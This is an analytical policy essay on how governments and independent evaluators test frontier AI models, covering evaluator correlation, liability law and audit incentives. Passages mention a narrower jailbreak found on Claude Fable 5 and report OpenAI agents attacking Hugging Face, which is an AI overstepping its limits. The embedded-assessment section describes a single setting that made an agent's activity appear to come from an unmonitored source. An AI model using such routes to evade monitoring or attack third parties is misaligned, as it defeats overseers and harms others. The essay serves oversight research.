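| Release | What the developer said | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025) | UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger | How many of the reported weaknesses remained |
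| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Governments, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak | How much of that time was the governments' |
| Fable 5's return (summer 2026) | CAISI's researchers called the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Which attacks they tried |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (late 2026) | UK AISI tested the model before release | How the public version, with stricter safeguards, would have done |

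The first statement about Fable 5 could easily mislead a customer who didn't know what "universal" meant. Three days after the launch, the government restricted the model over a narrower technique that the statement had not ruled out.

No published survey or experiment appears to have tested how people understand statements like these about AI. For drugs, Schwartz and Woloshin surveyed almost 3,000 American adults for *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (2011) and found that 39% wrongly believed the FDA approved only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% that it approved only drugs without serious side effects. Some people will probably overestimate a government test of an AI model in the same way, even though the test doesn't approve the model. A short explanation did help people choose the drug with better evidence, so a disclaimer may work if people see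 it while they are choosing. But few customers are likely to look for one in an institute's technical report.

### Do developers test less?

In the earlier model of developers considering a harmful release, a developer wrongly releases 16% of the time using only its own evidence, and 8% of the time if it also has an equally precise government finding. If it then cuts its own testing so much that its typical error doubles, it wrongly releases about 13% of the time, which is still less often than with no government test.

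The developer ends up worse off only if it gives up more precision than the government adds. That could easily happen if the government test is weak. If the government's finding is one eighth as precise as the developer's own evidence, the benefit disappears once the developer's typical error grows by about 7%.

If all five developers share an equally precise finding and let their own errors double, the chance that at least one releases rises only from 24% to 26%. The chance that all five release rises from 0.4% to about 4%, because their decisions now depend much more on the same finding.

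Developers' disclosures since the American agreements of 2024 suggest that they have mostly expanded their testing. OpenAI used several private evaluators as well as government institutes for o3, and it did more of its own testing on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for mandatory third-party testing of models above a threshold of computing power, in a June essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an Illinois bill requiring annual independent audits.

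In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to test models, down from months. The people it interviewed blamed competition, so the report is not evidence that government testing caused the cut. But it suggests that OpenAI's agreement with the government did not prevent it.

None of this shows what the companies would have done without government tests. Their models became much more dangerous over the same period, which was a good reason to test more.

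### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, Boeing and the FAA are a well-documented case of a company and its regulator relying on each other too much. The FAA lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft, partly because they know the designs better than FAA staff do.

The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but the FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know this and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensors set off MCAS on flights in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

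In 2020, a House transportation committee inquiry found that Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf had failed to pass on important information. Foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's certification. After the crashes, Boeing pointed out that the aircraft had gone through the same certification process as its earlier models.

The AI institutes are in a better position than the FAA because they run their own tests instead of delegating them to the developer. But they too depend on the developer to give them the right version of a model and tell them about later changes. Boeing made MCAS more powerful after its first safety analysis. If an AI developer also made a change after the test, such as weakening a safeguard, customers could be relying on results for a different product. There is no public evidence that this has caused harm in AI. The FAA's certificate was also legally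 required to sell the aircraft, which gave everyone more reason to treat it as conclusive.

### When federal review blocks a lawsuit

In the United States, people injured by a product can generally sue its maker under state law. Three Supreme Court cases show when a federal review removes that right.

The first two concerned medical devices. A 1976 law bars states from setting requirements for devices that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the faulty part because it was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Such reviews took about 20 hours on average. The Court allowed her suit because the FDA had not set any requirements for the part's design.

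*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst while a doctor was widening a patient's coronary artery. The catheter had gone through the FDA's full approval process, which took about 1,200 hours on average, and Medtronic could not change its design without the FDA's permission. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the patient could not sue on the grounds that the device should have been safer than the FDA required.

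In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court upheld a verdict for a musician who lost her forearm to gangrene after an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug and its label after a review at least as serious as the one for the catheter. But Congress had not given drug makers the protection it gave device makers, and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA.

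A thorough review therefore blocked lawsuits only where Congress had provided for that. Today's AI tests are closer to the quick review in *Lohr*. They are often short, set no requirements, and leave the developer free to change its model. No law gives them even the limited effect that device reviews have on lawsuits. A court would be very unlikely to dismiss a lawsuit just because CAISI had tested the model.

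A test could still influence what a court considers reasonable care. The law firm Ropes & Gray said of Executive Order 14409 that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". A developer that took part might then look careful even if the test was shallow. This is a prediction, and no court appears to have ruled on it yet.

### California's SB 813

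California considered giving AI developers much stronger protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a draft under which private organisations, chosen by the state's attorney general, would certify AI models. A developer that had not acted intentionally would have a complete defence in court if its certified model injured someone or damaged property. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

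The committee objected that certified developers would have "little economic reason to continuously assess emerging risks". Companies using a certified model would even have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them might make a later injury look intentional. Certifiers competing for business might also lower their standards. The committee argued from incentives and gave no data, but the rating agencies had the same problem with competition before 2008.

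Lawmakers then weakened the protection in stages:

- In spring 2025 they replaced the complete defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).
- By January 2026 the presumption was no longer among the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).
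- The version signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm.

A developer can mention an audit in its defence but can't win a case just by having had one. California must also announce prominently that it does not endorse any AI system, so its lawmakers evidently thought people might misunderstand the state's role.

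Removing the protection meant that fewer developers would volunteer for audits, which the law does not require. TechNet, an industry group, had complained in January that the bill lacked "clear incentives". But keeping the protection would have taken away injured people's right to sue. The law concerns private auditors, so it is only indirect evidence of how legislators would treat a government test.

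### Federal proposals and state law

Members of Congress have proposed a different trade, in which federal oversight would replace some state laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would have blocked for three years state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. Its stated purpose, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), was to let the federal government "establish testing, evaluation, and oversight frameworks". The draft also included a voluntary federal testing programme, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

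Developers would not have had to pass a test to get this exemption. States would also have lost their powers while federal officials were still designing the tests, so scrutiny could have fallen before anything replaced it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year block because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

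The same two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require annual independent audits of large frontier developers and stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep stricter rules than the federal ones (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). The new text was still unpublished at the end of November.

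Both proposals left laws of general application in place, which should include the ordinary right to sue over an injury, so neither would have had the same effect as *Riegel*.

In September, senators were discussing a stronger federal substitute for state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would override those laws, but would also require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. The text was still unpublished, and the negotiators disagreed about who would run the tests.

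Another approach is to keep developers open to lawsuits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute therefore thought the proposal needed liability for severe harms as a backstop, without a blanket exemption for developers. That seems right, because otherwise a model could be released without an effective check if CAISI were understaffed.

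### Findings that led to more scrutiny

Government findings can also give critics something to cite. After the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, cited the results on jailbreaks and biology as evidence of danger, argued for more oversight, and asked Congress to give the American institute formal authority. The group went further than the testers had, comparing the model to biologists offering to help terrorists design a virus, although the institutes had not tested the model's knowledge of biological weapons. At least in this case, a reader who went beyond the institutes' caveats became more worried.

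Government testing has also led to scrutiny of the agencies involved. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised Executive Order 14409 for letting the National Security Agency's director both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes.

These examples are better evidence than anything yet available on how the public reads government tests, but they come from professional critics, who were already looking for problems. Critics also need published findings to cite, and CAISI apparently no longer publishes any on named American models.

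Courts may be able to obtain findings that the public cannot. Ropes & Gray warned companies that information they shared with the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities might later come out under subpoena. The same could happen to a confidential test report. The government test might then be the strongest evidence against a developer that released its model despite a serious warning.

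## Is one joint assessment better than several independent evaluators?

A court, a customer or a rival developer would probably trust a government finding more if other evaluators had reached the same conclusion. How much more they should trust it depends on whether the evaluators tend to make the same mistakes.

### What another evaluator is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that several sources with related errors provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose *n* evaluators each estimate how dangerous a model is. They are equally accurate, each with an error variance of 1, and any two of their errors have a correlation of *c*. The error in their average estimate then has a variance of

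(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)/*n*.

With *m* independent evaluators, the variance would be 1/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*),

which is how Broomell and Budescu (2009) write the result in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth only 1.67 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 2. Half the variance in each evaluator's error is common to them all, and averaging reduces only the other half.

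| Number of evaluators | Worth if *c* is 0.2 | Worth if *c* is 0.5 | Worth if *c* is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| Upper limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

A sixth evaluator whose errors had the same 0.5 correlation with those of the other five would add the equivalent of only 0.05 independent evaluators. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, likewise concluded that another correlated expert usually adds very little. But an evaluator whose method led to unrelated errors would add 1. Even if its typical error were twice as large as the others', it would add 0.25, about five times as much as another evaluator of the same kind.

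In the earlier model of five developers considering a harmful release, at least one goes ahead 24% of the time when they all see the same single evaluator's finding. This falls to 15% if they all see the combined finding of five evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding a sixth evaluator of the same kind barely changes that figure, but adding one whose errors are unrelated to the others' lowers it to 8%.

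A different method may help less if the same people use it. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, studied people's estimates of statistical correlations and found that adding another expert generally improved accuracy much more than adding another method. This suggests that UK AISI could not replace a second team by running a second kind of test itself. Accuracy improved most when Winkler and Clemen averaged estimates from only the experts who did particularly well individually, which is a reason not to add weak evaluators just to have more of them.

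Nobody appears to have measured *c* for AI evaluators. In other fields, experts often agree closely. Broomell and Budescu cite average correlations of 0.60 among thirteen *Time* magazine staff forecasting advertising sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures overstate the problem because they are correlations between judgments, and good judges also agree when they are right.

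Broomell and Budescu also modelled why experts agree. A central factor was how closely related the experts' pieces of evidence were. Two AI evaluators in different countries could therefore make similar errors if they ran similar tests.

### What keeps evaluators independent

Separate tests and separate staff make evaluators less likely to share an error. Separate funding, secure access and the right to publish also protect them from pressure to favour the developer. This protection matters because averaging their results does not remove a bias they all share.

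Few evaluators have all five safeguards. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own set of software tasks and had unusually good access, including to a version without guardrails and to the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what METR published. METR disclosed this at the top of the page, so readers could allow for it, but they could not tell whether OpenAI had asked for changes.

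The table compares the main kinds of evaluator on what is publicly known.

| Evaluator | Tests | Staff and funding | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Mostly its own, some public | British government | Voluntary, and reportedly restricted for some models in September 2026 | Publishes results for named models |
| CAISI (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) | Its own and public ones | US government, with staff reportedly answering informally to a White House office | Voluntary, often with safeguards reduced | No recent reports on named American models |
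| METR | Its own software tasks | Private non-profit | Agreed with each developer | OpenAI had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol account |
| Apollo Research | Includes tests of whether models know they are being tested | Private organisation | Agreed with each developer, and under a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Meta reported some of its findings for it |
| Commercial auditors | Often check a company against written rules | The audited company usually pays | Set by contract | Set by contract or law |

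The two government institutes depend least on developers' money, but both are exposed to White House decisions. Private evaluators are less exposed to those decisions but more exposed to developers, so using both kinds protects against the loss of either. In September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked Anthropic to withhold Claude Opus 5.5 from UK AISI, METR was still able to evaluate the model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists that evaluation as a partnership and dates it 22 September, the day the model launched. METR's evaluation was only a partial substitute for UK AISI's, because METR concentrates on what models can do autonomously.

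### When several evaluators agreed

Evaluators can agree on a finding that leaves out other weaknesses, as happened with Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic, none of the teams that attacked the model's safeguards before release, including teams from the US government and UK AISI, found a universal jailbreak, but researchers at Amazon found a narrower one.

The evaluators may all have been right about universal jailbreaks, but their agreement covered only that kind of weakness and did not rule out other important ones. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the teams tried the same attacks.

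The formula for correlated evaluators applies to averaged results, so it does not quite fit a search for flaws, where one team's discovery of a real flaw is valid even if four others missed it. Different methods still matter, because teams that try the same attacks tend to miss the same flaws.

### The Gujarat experiment

There is good experimental evidence on how to make auditors more truthful, but it comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could cause heavy pollution must submit an audit every year, and they normally choose and pay the auditor themselves. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, less than the cost of a proper audit for most plants. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

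Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 plants under the old rules. For the other 233, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
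- They had independent engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. When the colleges took their own readings, 59% were above the limit. The auditors' false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

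| Readings between 75% and 100% of the particle limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Independent checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported that a plant met the limit in 29% of readings. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced theirs the most.

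Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement came at least partly from better incentives and not just from better auditors. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They thought the changes reinforced one another. For example, random checks alone would do little if an auditor could still win more business by being lenient.

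A second part of the study, just as relevant to the number of evaluators, roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year per plant. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a separate report on the project, states that the regulator cited more plants for violations, but that a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. In Gujarat, then, changing the auditors' incentives achieved more than adding inspections.

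Two differences make the results harder to apply to AI. First, the regulator in Gujarat could punish plants, and in the year before the study it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of those in the sample. AI developers usually face no penalty for a bad test result, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that they have no obligation to listen to the evaluators. Second, a pollution reading is easier to check than a claim that a model lacks some ability, because a second team may also miss an ability the model has. Still, a second team could repeat a random share of an AI evaluator's tests on the same version of a model, which would at least expose careless or invented results.

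### The costs of having several evaluators

Every additional evaluator needs access to the model, which creates another opportunity for a leak or theft. If each had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, independent of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10% with five evaluators. As with the unilateralist's curse, the risk again grows with numbers because one careless evaluator is enough. An attacker who stole an evaluator's login details might get a version of the model without safeguards. Some evaluators can also see the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, and Charnock and colleagues write in their earlier paper on outside access that people can use these to work out details of the model's size and design.

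Developers also have to spend staff time vetting evaluators, setting up their access and answering their questions. Evaluators are scarce. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that evaluation organisations may have to take staff away from pre-deployment tests to do other kinds of assessment. Adding a second evaluator may therefore leave another developer's model without a thorough test.

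Independent evaluators can also disagree, which lets a developer heed only the most favourable verdict. Suppose five evaluators with independent errors report to the five developers in the model. If each developer correctly combines the average of the reports with its own evidence, the chance that at least one makes the harmful release is about 2%. If each believes only the most favourable report and treats it as an ordinary finding, the chance is about 62%, higher than the 58% with no outside evaluation.

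Issuers of mortgage securities could choose among rating agencies in much the same way. A developer would find it harder to choose among evaluators like this if it had to name them before they began and publish all their conclusions. Two evaluators can also disagree without either being wrong. METR warned that one of its measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its own analytical choices, so another careful team could have published a different number.

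### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators much the same access as the developer's employees, usually at its offices. They can examine internal systems, read documents and question staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe the first, in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitored its own AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from a source that Anthropic did not monitor. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have been very unlikely to notice this.

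In that case, a different method added something new. Another team testing the model from outside, however skilled, would probably have missed the flaw because it was in the company's systems rather than the model.

The second embedded assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two. They had to examine about 1,300 records of agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. That analysis cost roughly $400,000 in computing charges. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they estimated that the records were missing about 10% of the OpenAI agents' activity.

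In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with continuing access, desks in its offices and company laptops. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay in place continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and keep control of what they write. Under their proposal, developers could remove sensitive details but not findings that were merely embarrassing. OpenAI had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the account did not clearly meet that standard.

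Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for months may become too sympathetic to them, or hope to be hired. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, having colleagues outside the developer review their findings, and making them wait before they take a job there. But frequent rotation is difficult when so few people can do the work. METR took part in the first two assessments, and if it also led most later ones, a blind spot in its methods could affect several developers at once.

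Embedded assessments also measure something different from most pre-deployment tests. The paper focuses on how companies control the AI they use internally. Assessing this fills a gap in government testing, but it provides little evidence about whether someone outside the company could misuse a model after its release.

### The White House Accord and Illinois's SB 315

Under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, each developer that signed is to hire its own external auditor by the end of the year, which is close to the old system in Gujarat. The signatories could improve on this at little cost by paying into a common fund and letting a neutral body assign the auditors. Few auditors are qualified, and those with a conflict of interest would often have to be excluded, but even a random choice between two or three would make it harder for a company to pick the most lenient.

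Illinois's SB 315 has the advantage of being compulsory. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the section of the law that contains these duties, according to a note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

But the developer still hires the auditor, and the audit checks compliance rather than how dangerous a model is. A company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model. A yearly audit is also slow compared with the pace of releases. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Opus 5.5 three weeks later. These audits are better suited to catching a company that breaks its own rules than to informing any one release.

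### Separate tests, interpreted together

In 2024, the American and British institutes ran separate tests and then interpreted the results together, which is a promising design. For OpenAI's o1, they published hacking scores that seemed to conflict, along with one conclusion that fitted both. This made it hard for OpenAI to quote one score and ignore the other.

This design has much of the benefit of both several evaluators and a common assessment, because separate tests make errors less correlated and a single published report gives every developer the same combined evidence. Its main weakness in 2024 was that the two teams' methods were too similar. An evaluator with inside access, or one that studied how people use a model's help, would probably add more than a third institute running similar hacking tasks.

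Broomell and Budescu quote an earlier researcher's observation that open discussion makes experts' judgments overlap more. Each team should therefore record its own results and conclusions before it sees the other's, and the joint report should include any disagreement that remains. Otherwise, readers may think two teams reached the same view independently when one went along with the other.
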